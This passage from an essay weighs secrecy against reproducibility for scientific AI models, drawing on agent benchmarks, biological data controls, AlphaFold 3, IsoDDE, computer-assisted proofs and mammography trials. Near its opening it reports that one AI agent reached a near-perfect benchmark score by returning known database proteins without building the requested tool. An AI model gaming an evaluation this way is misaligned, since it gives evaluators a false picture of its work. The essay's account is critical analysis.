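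The last row leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 100% without rebuilding the tool. It supplied structures from a collection of known proteins instead of training a model to design new ones. Between 86% and 98% of its answers were nearly identical to proteins already in a public database.

The best genuine attempt to reproduce RFdiffusion3, by Claude Opus 5, scored 60%. But almost none of its 100 designs contained a beta sheet, one of the two most common structures in proteins, while 98 of 100 designs from the original tool did. This did not lower the score. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore concluded that no agent had clearly reproduced even the part of RFdiffusion3 that they tested.

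The agents may have failed because they had too little computing power, and an agent with more might succeed. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's published training code within the same limits, it also scored 0%. They did not adjust the code for the shorter run, so this result doesn't prove that the task was impossible.

A score of 100% would not mean that an agent had fully reproduced a tool. A molecule can be chemically valid but useless as a drug, and the RFdiffusion3 test did not cover the tool's ability to design proteins around other molecules. A score above 100% also doesn't mean a better tool, because the agents were optimizing for the main measure, which the original developers had less reason to do.

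The agents may also have remembered the tools from their training. An AI judge found clear or possible signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts. Of these, 17 involved ProteinMPNN and three involved the closed tool.

The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool, whereas retraining AlphaFold 2 from scratch took dozens of academics. For simple tools, then, withholding the code offers little protection if the training data are available. Withholding details of the method may not add much either. For ProteinMPNN, the full paper raised the average score only from 84.5% to 92.2%. But the study provides little evidence about a model like GPT-Rosalind, because nobody could retrain the large general model behind it on one processor in 12 hours.

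The ease of rebuilding a method can help honest researchers too. If a developer claims that a published method works well, outsiders can have an agent build a version and test it. This would test the method rather than the developer's own model, and a poor result might be the agent's fault. Still, a good result would support the claim without anyone seeing the developer's code.

### Restricting data instead of models

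Because the agents had the training data in every attempt, Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest looking more closely at controls on data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five tiers by how much they might help an AI model create a dangerous pathogen. The lowest tier, which holds the vast majority of the data, would have no restrictions. *Bioinfohazards*, the Cognitive Revolution's page for a podcast interview with one of the researchers, gives an estimate that the proposal would restrict about 1% of biological data.

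For the more sensitive tiers, approved researchers would work in secure computing environments. They would send their code to the data, and only outputs that had passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to analyze patient records.

Some evidence suggests this could work. Two biological models did worse on related tasks when their developers left certain sensitive data out of training. The proposal focuses on newly created data because governments can't recall what is already public.

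Controlling access to dangerous data could make science easier to check. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers would then have less reason to worry about releasing some models. Outsiders could inspect models trained on the other 99% or so of the data. Checking would remain difficult within the restricted tiers, because the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data could not leave the secure environment. Approved researchers could still rerun an analysis there, much as cascad does with confidential economic data in France.

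The proposal assumes that a model needs sensitive data to gain a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn enough from ordinary data, in which case they would have to revise the tiers. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, also supports tiered access but considers it an open question how much data the controls would have to cover.

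The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that researchers shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and that vaccine developers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but officials would have had to make that decision before they knew how serious this one was. An automatic rule might work better, such as lifting restrictions on data about any new virus that has infected a certain number of people. But it would release the most sensitive data just when the virus was attracting the most attention.

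### The best arguments for each side

Singh concluded from Epic's failure that hospitals need more open-source models, which they can test easily and turn off if unhelpful. The scientists who met at the World Health Organization wanted openness because health officials around the world needed the information. Even the NSABB supports unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and immediate risk.

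These arguments are strong because errors in scientific models are common, while a catastrophic attack may never happen. Restrictions also fall most heavily on researchers who follow the rules, and a capable attacker might steal the model or build another. Ron Atlas, a biologist at the University of Louisville, told Holtcamp that the United States can classify its own research but not anyone else's.

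Supporters of restriction reply that one pandemic could do more harm than thousands of ordinary errors. They can also point out that a government or developer can lift a restriction later but can't take back a published file. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought the H5N1 experiments should never have taken place and that scientists could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Restrictions can also be narrow. Holtcamp cites a review of 3,444 progress reports on US-funded research in which an initial screening flagged only 2.9% of the reports as possibly open to misuse.

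The point about irreversibility is probably the best argument for restriction, but it applies only to information that would help an attacker. Hidden errors can also cause irreversible harm, such as a patient's death from a missed diagnosis.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a restriction is necessary. NSABB members had security clearances, so they could consider evidence that other scientists could not see. With a commercial model, the developer often supplies the evidence of danger and also profits from keeping the model closed. The developer may be right, but the public has little reason to trust its claim. An independent body could examine the evidence confidentially and publish its conclusion.

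### Is a model like a cipher?

Cryptographers have long argued that secrecy makes a system less safe. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, should need to stay secret.

The US government followed this principle when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the internet today. It invited designs in 1997, and cryptographers around the world spent years trying to break the 15 candidates. By contrast, the MIFARE Classic chip, used in many public transport cards, relied on a secret cipher. Researchers worked out the design in 2007 and 2008 and found that the cipher was weak.

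The analogy works well for a restricted model's safeguards. Suppose a developer vets its users and monitors their questions. If the monitoring depends on attackers not knowing how it works, it will fail once someone finds out. The developer can instead publish the general design, invite experts to attack it, and keep secret only passwords and similar credentials, which it can replace if they leak.

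Treating a model's weights like a cryptographic key works badly. Cryptographers don't need to inspect a key for mistakes, because almost any random key is as good as another. But a scientific model's mistakes are in its weights, so keeping the weights secret hides what outsiders want to check. A developer also can't make stolen weights harmless by changing its own copy, because the stolen copy will still work.

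Publishing a cipher's design doesn't give attackers the key, but publishing the design of a dangerous biological tool may help them build one. The ReproBAIT results suggest that this help will matter more as coding agents improve. Cryptographers can also replace a broken cipher, but nobody can redesign the human body to resist a new pathogen. The analogy therefore supports openness about safeguards much more than about dangerous capabilities.

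### Weights, methods, data and test results

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| What stays secret | Errors this can hide | Misuse this can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Faults that queries are unlikely to reveal | Running the model unsupervised, or training it to stop refusing |
| Methods and code | The reason a model fails, such as a badly chosen input | Rebuilding the model, though perhaps not for long |
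| Training data | Mislabeled samples, and test answers the model had already seen | Building a dangerous ability into any model |
| Test results | High failure rates and poor calibration | Very little, except for tests of dangerous abilities |

The case for secrecy is weakest for ordinary test results. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, but a hospital could use that information to protect patients. How a test defines the condition matters as much as the score. If hospitals had known that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, they could have asked for a better test before relying on its model.

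Whether to publish methods is harder to decide. Publishing the list of search terms behind a harmless tool like Google Flu Trends could have taught outsiders a lot at little risk. For a dangerous tool, withholding the method may still delay an attacker, but developers shouldn't count on the delay lasting. A company's wish to protect its product, as in the dispute over AlphaFold 3's code, does not by itself show that releasing the code would be dangerous.

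Weights and sensitive data deserve the most protection when a model has a dangerous ability, because their release can't be undone. But most scientific models don't design pathogens, and most biological data would fall into Bloomfield and colleagues' unrestricted tier. The risk of bioweapons doesn't justify withholding the weights of a model that predicts crop yields.

Tests of dangerous abilities are the main exception to publishing results. An attacker could use a detailed score to choose which model to steal, and a list of questions that got past the safeguards would be even more useful. The developer can give these details to a confidential auditor and publish only the auditor's overall finding, along with the complete results of all other tests.

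## Do scientists accept results they cannot reproduce?

Scientists often accept results they can't reproduce, but accepting a result can mean several things. A chemist may believe it, cite it, build on it or, as a referee or editor, help to publish it. A chemist who believes a result commits to little and can easily change their mind. A citation may show only that somebody made a claim. Building on a result requires something usable, such as a theorem, a number or a program. Readers can take publication in a journal as a sign that referees had a fair chance to find mistakes.

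Scientists can think a result is probably sound and still object to how it was published. In May 2024, more than 1,000 scientists protested the way *Nature* had published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Yet Stephanie Wankowicz, who helped write the protest letter, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the model was probably very good science.

### Trust and the experimenters' regress

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists have to rely on testimony they can't check. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetimes of certain short-lived particles. No author had the time or the expertise to do the whole experiment, so each took most of the evidence on trust. A physicist who refused to do this would know very little physics. Hardwig concluded from such cases that people can rationally believe a claim without seeing the evidence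 if they have good reason to think someone else has good evidence for it.

By this rule, relying on a developer's word can be rational, but only if there is good reason to trust the developer. A physicist at ATLAS can question the colleague who calibrated the detector, and the rival team at CMS has an incentive to expose mistakes. A reader of a company's report on a restricted model usually can't question the company's engineers, and rivals can't rerun the work.

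The sociologist Harry Collins described how scientists who try to repeat an experiment may be unable to tell whether a failure means that the original result was wrong or that the new attempt was flawed. From 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminum bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves of that strength or the new detectors were bad, but the obvious way to test a detector was to see whether it found the waves, which required knowing whether there were any to find. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress* in *Changing Order* (1985), and argued that physicists escaped it partly by judging one another's competence and reputation.

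The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed, and the details of the dispute mostly support him. Weber's critics tested their detectors with artificial pulses of known size. They also found that Weber had reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose clocks were about four hours apart. Reputation may have influenced whose arguments were heard, but physicists also had ordinary technical reasons for rejecting Weber's claim.

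A similar regress can arise when outsiders rebuild an AI model from a published description. DeepMind never released the code of its chess program, AlphaZero, so chess enthusiasts built their own version, Leela Chess Zero. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* recalled that Leela had been clearly weaker, and concluded that DeepMind's paper had left out too much or that DeepMind had been lucky. Another replied that Leela had since overtaken AlphaZero. The early failure therefore wasn't good evidence against DeepMind's claim.

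Researchers can usually avoid this regress with protein structures because laboratories have already measured many of them. They can score a rebuilt model against those measurements without assuming anything about the original. The regress is much harder to avoid for predictions that nobody can yet check by measurement.

### AlphaFold 3 appears without its code

On May 8, 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a company launched to apply DeepMind's research to drug discovery, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and DeepMind reported an improvement of at least 50% over existing methods for these combinations. The paper included *pseudocode*, a step-by-step description of the algorithms in a form computers can't run, but not the code or the weights.

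Anyone could use AlphaFold 3 on a public website for non-commercial work, so it was not a restricted model in the strict sense. But the site allowed only ten predictions a day, later twenty, and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. A chemist could not enter a new drug candidate, even though a central claim of the AlphaFold 3 paper was that the model could handle such molecules.

One of the referees, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, repeatedly asked for the code and never got it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. According to GEN, *Nature* then published the revised paper without letting him review it, though he contacted the journal several times.

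In an open letter to the editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao, Dunbrack and seven colleagues objected that withholding AlphaFold3's code had compromised peer review, and that the website's limits kept scientists from testing the paper's broad claims. They wrote that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and even then nobody could be sure that it matched the original. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought DeepMind had disclosed too little for a scientific paper, though enough for an announcement on a company website.

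Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal accepts that authors sometimes can't share code openly. Its editors weigh several factors, including biosecurity, and may accept alternatives such as pseudocode, which the referees had seen. An editorial on May 22 added that private companies fund most of the world's research but don't publish most of it in journals, so journals should work with them to get more of it peer-reviewed.

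Biosecurity was a poor justification for keeping AlphaFold 3 closed. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts, and John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said they had found the added risk far smaller than the benefits. Johnson (2024) points out in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* that Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind had given a commercial reason, protecting Isomorphic's drug discovery business. Johnson also recalls that DeepMind had handled an earlier model, AlphaMissense, differently, publishing the code in 2023 but holding back parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses.

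The editorial's argument is stronger, because a journal that never makes exceptions may drive companies away from peer review. But its strength depends on how much referees can still check when an exception is made. Referees could judge whether AlphaFold 3's design made sense and whether its tests were suitable, but they couldn't run it on a protein of their choice. Johnson would have preferred DeepMind to post the paper as a preprint until it was ready to release the materials. That would have given readers the same information without *Nature*'s endorsement.

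Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who builds open versions of AlphaFold, complained to GEN that *Nature* seemed to expect code from academics but not from an industrial laboratory. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford called the paper an advertisement, or at best a white paper.

Outsiders ran one useful test before the code came out. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University, who had endorsed the letter, used the public website to enter AlphaFold 3's predictions in the 2024 round of CASP, the blind protein-structure contest. He found only a modest gain over AlphaFold 2 for proteins, roughly in line with DeepMind's own figures. But the website's limits ruled out a similar test with unfamiliar drug-like molecules.

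### The release and the rebuilt versions

Soon after the letter appeared, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs announced the release about six months later, on November 11, 2024. Scientists could download the code but not the weights. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) told other users of molecular software that they had to apply for the weights with a form, approval took two or three days, and the license excluded commercial use.

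The release made possible a test that the website had not allowed. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues published *Runs N' Poses*, a benchmark of about 2,600 recently measured structures in which a protein holds a small molecule. At the website's ten predictions a day, one person would have needed 260 days to run it, and most of the molecules weren't on the website's list. The researchers sorted the structures by how closely each resembled the models' training data. AlphaFold 3 and its imitators did well on structures that were similar to the training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Isomorphic Labs now acknowledges this weakness.

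Exact reproduction is difficult even with the code and weights. AlphaFold 3 starts from random numbers, which a user can fix by choosing a *seed*. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compares runs on three kinds of processor and finds that the same seed can lead to a different best guess.

Meanwhile, other groups had been rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the paper. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* mentions two early attempts. Chai-1 came with its own restrictions, while a version from Ligo Biosciences was free to use but had only some of the model's abilities. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 without restrictions in November 2024, and the Chinese company ByteDance followed with Protenix in January 2025. ByteDance's team reported having to correct typographical errors in the published description and settle some ambiguous steps. Similarly, Collins found in the early 1970s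 that none of the physicists he studied managed to build a new type of laser from written sources alone.

Matching AlphaFold 3 under equal conditions took longer. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance describes Protenix-v1, released in February 2026, as the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests with the same training-data cutoff date, model size and computing budget for predictions. The release came 21 months after the *Nature* paper.

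These rebuilt models replicate the claim that the method works. They don't reproduce the scores in the *Nature* paper, since each group trained its own model. They also share errors with the original, because all of them learned from the same public archive of protein structures and several trained partly on AlphaFold's own predictions. Still, together they show that DeepMind's results did not depend on an undisclosed trick.

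### IsoDDE and what its acceptance consisted of

On February 10, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), a successor to AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE is fully restricted, since the public has no way to query it. The company uses it for its own drug programs and has versions for its pharmaceutical partners.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in *Runs N' Poses*. On a difficult set of antibodies attached to their targets, it produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an open model from the team behind Boltz-1. The second ratio is so large partly because Boltz-2 did badly, succeeding on about 5% of the cases at most. The company also says that IsoDDE is more accurate than slow physics-based simulations at predicting how tightly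 a drug binds.

The evidence is in Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a 27-page technical report on a public archive that does not peer-review submissions. The benchmarks are public, so readers know what the model was tested on, but none was a blind test for IsoDDE. One came from CASP's 2024 round, whose answers were public by the time Isomorphic published. Readers therefore have to take the company's word that the answers did not influence training or the choice of which model to present.

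Specialists were impressed anyway. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance but complained that nobody outside Isomorphic knew the details. He thought its results on molecules very unlike the training data suggested that the company had done something new. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals was more guarded, because Isomorphic had been seeking access to drug companies' private structures and outsiders couldn't tell how much those had helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data mattered much, because the Boltz team was making progress with public data.

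These specialists mostly believed the scores but disagreed about what produced them. The cause matters to anyone who wants to match the results, because a university laboratory can copy a better algorithm but not a contract with a drug company. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said only that the advance combined computing power, data and algorithms, and that the company had no plans to reveal more.

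Researchers also adopted IsoDDE's scores as a target, and Corso described them as a new baseline to match and then pass. In July 2026 a group at Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, an open model described in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), and reported that the model had reached IsoDDE's level on several benchmarks. Training took about 414,000 GPU-hours (47 years on a single chip), more computing time than most university laboratories could afford.

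OpenDDE makes Isomorphic's antibody results more believable, because a second group came close to them with its own model. But the support is narrower than the announcement suggests. OpenDDE's developers concentrated on proteins that bind other proteins and don't claim that the model is optimized for drug-like molecules, the area where IsoDDE had most impressed AlQuraishi. They also say that OpenDDE still trails IsoDDE on antibodies. On a new test set of 164 recent structures, OpenDDE got 66% of the contacts between antibody and target right, compared with 51% for the best of five other open models, but the developers could not run IsoDDE on the set.

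Other researchers have declined to use IsoDDE's scores. In *STORM*, Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026) present a small, fast model for predicting how tightly molecules bind. They acknowledge that IsoDDE has the highest reported scores on several benchmarks, but they compare STORM with Boltz-2 instead because Isomorphic hasn't disclosed IsoDDE's training data and a better score might only reflect better data. The blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* goes further and says that third parties can't verify Isomorphic's claims without a way to query the model.

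On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion, although IsoDDE was still proprietary and the company's first clinical trials had not begun. Investors may have seen unpublished results, and they are funding future medicines, so their investment gives other scientists little evidence about the benchmark scores. Clinical trials will show whether particular drugs work, but not how many of IsoDDE's suggestions failed during development.

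### Proofs that nobody could read

Mathematicians faced a related problem long before AI, although in their case nobody was hiding anything. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They listed more than 1,800 arrangements of countries and argued by hand that every map must contain at least one. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours showing that none of them could occur in a smallest map that needs five colors, so four colors are always enough.

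The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* published Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in 1977. Most mathematicians accepted the theorem, though some were uneasy about the proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that it relied on a kind of experiment, because no mathematician could survey all of it. But the first serious error found was in the part done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, discovered it in 1981 after checking about 40% of that part, and Appel and Haken corrected it.

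In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof, gave up, and worked out their own version, with 633 arrangements and programs that others could run. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. By then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for most of the nearly thirty years since the announcement.

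Peer reviewers had more trouble with the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced the proof in August 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations and were too exhausted to go on.

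The *Annals* still published the written part of the proof in 2005. Hales was not satisfied with 99% and had already started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the whole proof. He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014, sixteen years after the announcement. The Riemann proof went through the same stages in a day because Alpöge released it in a form computers could check.

The Kepler referees and Dunbrack were each unable to verify a paper that a leading journal then published. The Kepler referees had all of Hales's material but ran out of energy, and anyone who doubted their verdict could continue checking the same files. Dunbrack, by contrast, asked for files that DeepMind had but would not hand over.

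### Google's mammography model and a Swedish trial

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI model could read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, better than the radiologists who had originally read them. On images from the United States, the model cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4. On British images, the reductions were 1.2 and 2.7 points. Google did not release the code, saying it depended too heavily on the company's internal tools.

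That October, *Nature* published an objection by Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues, *Transparency and Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the study described its model in too little detail for anyone to rebuild it, omitting, for example, the settings used in training. Without those details and the code, they saw the study as a promising claim that other scientists couldn't test. The group included Kundaje and Casey Greene, who regards openness as a route to rigor. Both took the same side in the dispute over AlphaFold 3 four years later.

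McKinney and colleagues published the missing settings but continued to withhold the model. They replied that nobody had settled who would be liable if an openly available medical program harmed a patient, and that companies need to be able to earn money from such technology. They also couldn't release the images, which belonged to hospitals and their patients. These were reasonable points, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model still had no independent evidence that it worked.

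The Swedish MASAI trial produced evidence of that kind for another company's software without examining its inner workings. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

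Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and didn't cause more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Earlier results from the same trial had shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

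The software was Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Hospitals can buy a license, but the company hasn't published the code, the weights or the training images, so Transpara was no more open than Google's model. The evidence for it was different, though. Researchers at Lund University led the trial, which enrolled women before anyone knew who would develop cancer and randomly assigned each woman to a procedure.

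Doctors are used to accepting treatments without knowing why they work. Surgeons relied on general anesthesia for more than a century before anyone could explain well how it works. Similarly, the trial showed that a procedure was effective, but not why the program scored an image as it did. Its results apply to the version of the program and the working arrangement it tested. A drug's formula stays the same from year to year, but ScreenPoint has since released newer versions of Transpara, and a hospital that buys one can't inspect it to see what has changed.

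### Journal rules and surveys

Johnson quotes *Nature*'s policy as requiring authors to make materials, data and code promptly available to readers "without undue qualifications". The AlphaFold 3 case showed that the editors can decide which qualifications are undue. *Science* has required authors to share code since 2011, but it published the AlphaMissense paper without the complete model.

Other rules deal with closed models more directly. The 2025 author checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, allows papers without code. Under the checklist, access to a closed model may be limited, for example to registered users, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI, authors should state which version they tested, whether and how others can access it, and any restrictions.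 A trial of a restricted model can fully comply, because the guideline requires only disclosure.

Requiring researchers to share data and code doesn't ensure that others can reproduce their results. Victoria Stodden and colleagues (2018) requested the data and code behind 204 papers published in *Science* after the journal introduced such a rule. They obtained them for 44% of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%. By that estimate, most papers in the sample were not reproducible, which suggests that AlphaFold 3 was not a rare exception.

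In Monya Baker's 2016 survey of 1,576 researchers for *Nature*, more than 70% had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment, and about half thought there was a significant reproducibility crisis. But fewer than a third believed that a failure to reproduce a result usually means the result is wrong, and most still trusted the papers in their field. In a 2024 survey by Kelly Cobey and colleagues of about 1,600 biomedical researchers, 72% agreed that their field had a reproducibility crisis.

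Both surveys probably drew more responses from people with strong views on reproducibility. Neither covered models that scientists aren't allowed to run, and failing to reproduce a result differs from being unable to try. Still, the surveys make it less surprising that specialists could believe IsoDDE's scores, since many scientists evidently treat reproduction as one kind of evidence among several.

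### Why do scientists accept such results?

The cases differ in what scientists were willing to accept.

| Result | Did specialists believe it? | What could they build on? | Did a journal publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-color proof, 1976 | Mostly, with some unease | The theorem | Yes, the next year |
| Kepler proof, 1998 | Mostly, and the referees were 99% certain | The theorem | Yes, after seven years |
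| Google's mammography model, 2020 | Critics withheld judgment | The general approach | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Many did, including critics | Predictions within the website's limits, and the pseudocode | Yes, over a referee's objection |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | Several did | Only the scores, as a target | No |

A good track record is the simplest explanation for why scientists believed the results from AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE. Johnson thought researchers had little reason to believe AlphaFold 3's results except that they came from the creators of AlphaFold 2, which had proved itself in a blind test in 2020. Google had no comparable record in reading mammograms, and its critics were less willing to trust its results. But a track record doesn't explain why *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. The people who signed the open letter knew DeepMind's record as well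 as anyone and still thought the journal should have insisted on it.

Blind tests seem to matter more when the stakes are higher. They persuaded biologists to accept AlphaFold 2 before its code was available, and the Swedish trial similarly helped Transpara gain acceptance. Specialists believed IsoDDE's scores without a blind test, but being wrong would have had almost no consequences for them, whereas a radiologist who trusts a bad program may miss a cancer.

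A model's usefulness better explains why people use it than why they believe in it. Epic's first sepsis model spread widely despite its poor accuracy, probably because it came with hospitals' record software. Outsiders praised IsoDDE even though it was of no use to them.

The developer's prestige is hard to separate from its track record, but one experiment came close. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent hundreds of referees the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known younger colleague. Of the referees who saw only the younger author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's. The names alone must have made the difference. Some referees may have used Smith's record as evidence of quality, which Hardwig's rule would allow, but they had the whole paper and could have judged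 it directly. DeepMind's name probably had some such effect on the referees and editors of *Nature*.

Scientists may also accept a result because they have no alternative. Physicists who wanted to study the Higgs boson had to rely on the two experiments that could produce it. Researchers predicting affinity in 2026 did have an alternative, the open model Boltz-2. It was weaker than IsoDDE, but Pandit and colleagues could examine it and build their comparison around it. Boltz-2 let researchers continue without IsoDDE's scores, though it didn't make anyone doubt them.

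Corso's reaction suggests another explanation, that specialists find a claim believable when they can see roughly how they would achieve it themselves. The Boltz team was already getting gains from public data, so Isomorphic's scores looked attainable. This is a real check because it relies on evidence that Isomorphic doesn't control. It works best for modest advances in fields with strong open research, and less well for results that surprise everyone, such as IsoDDE's success with unfamiliar molecules.
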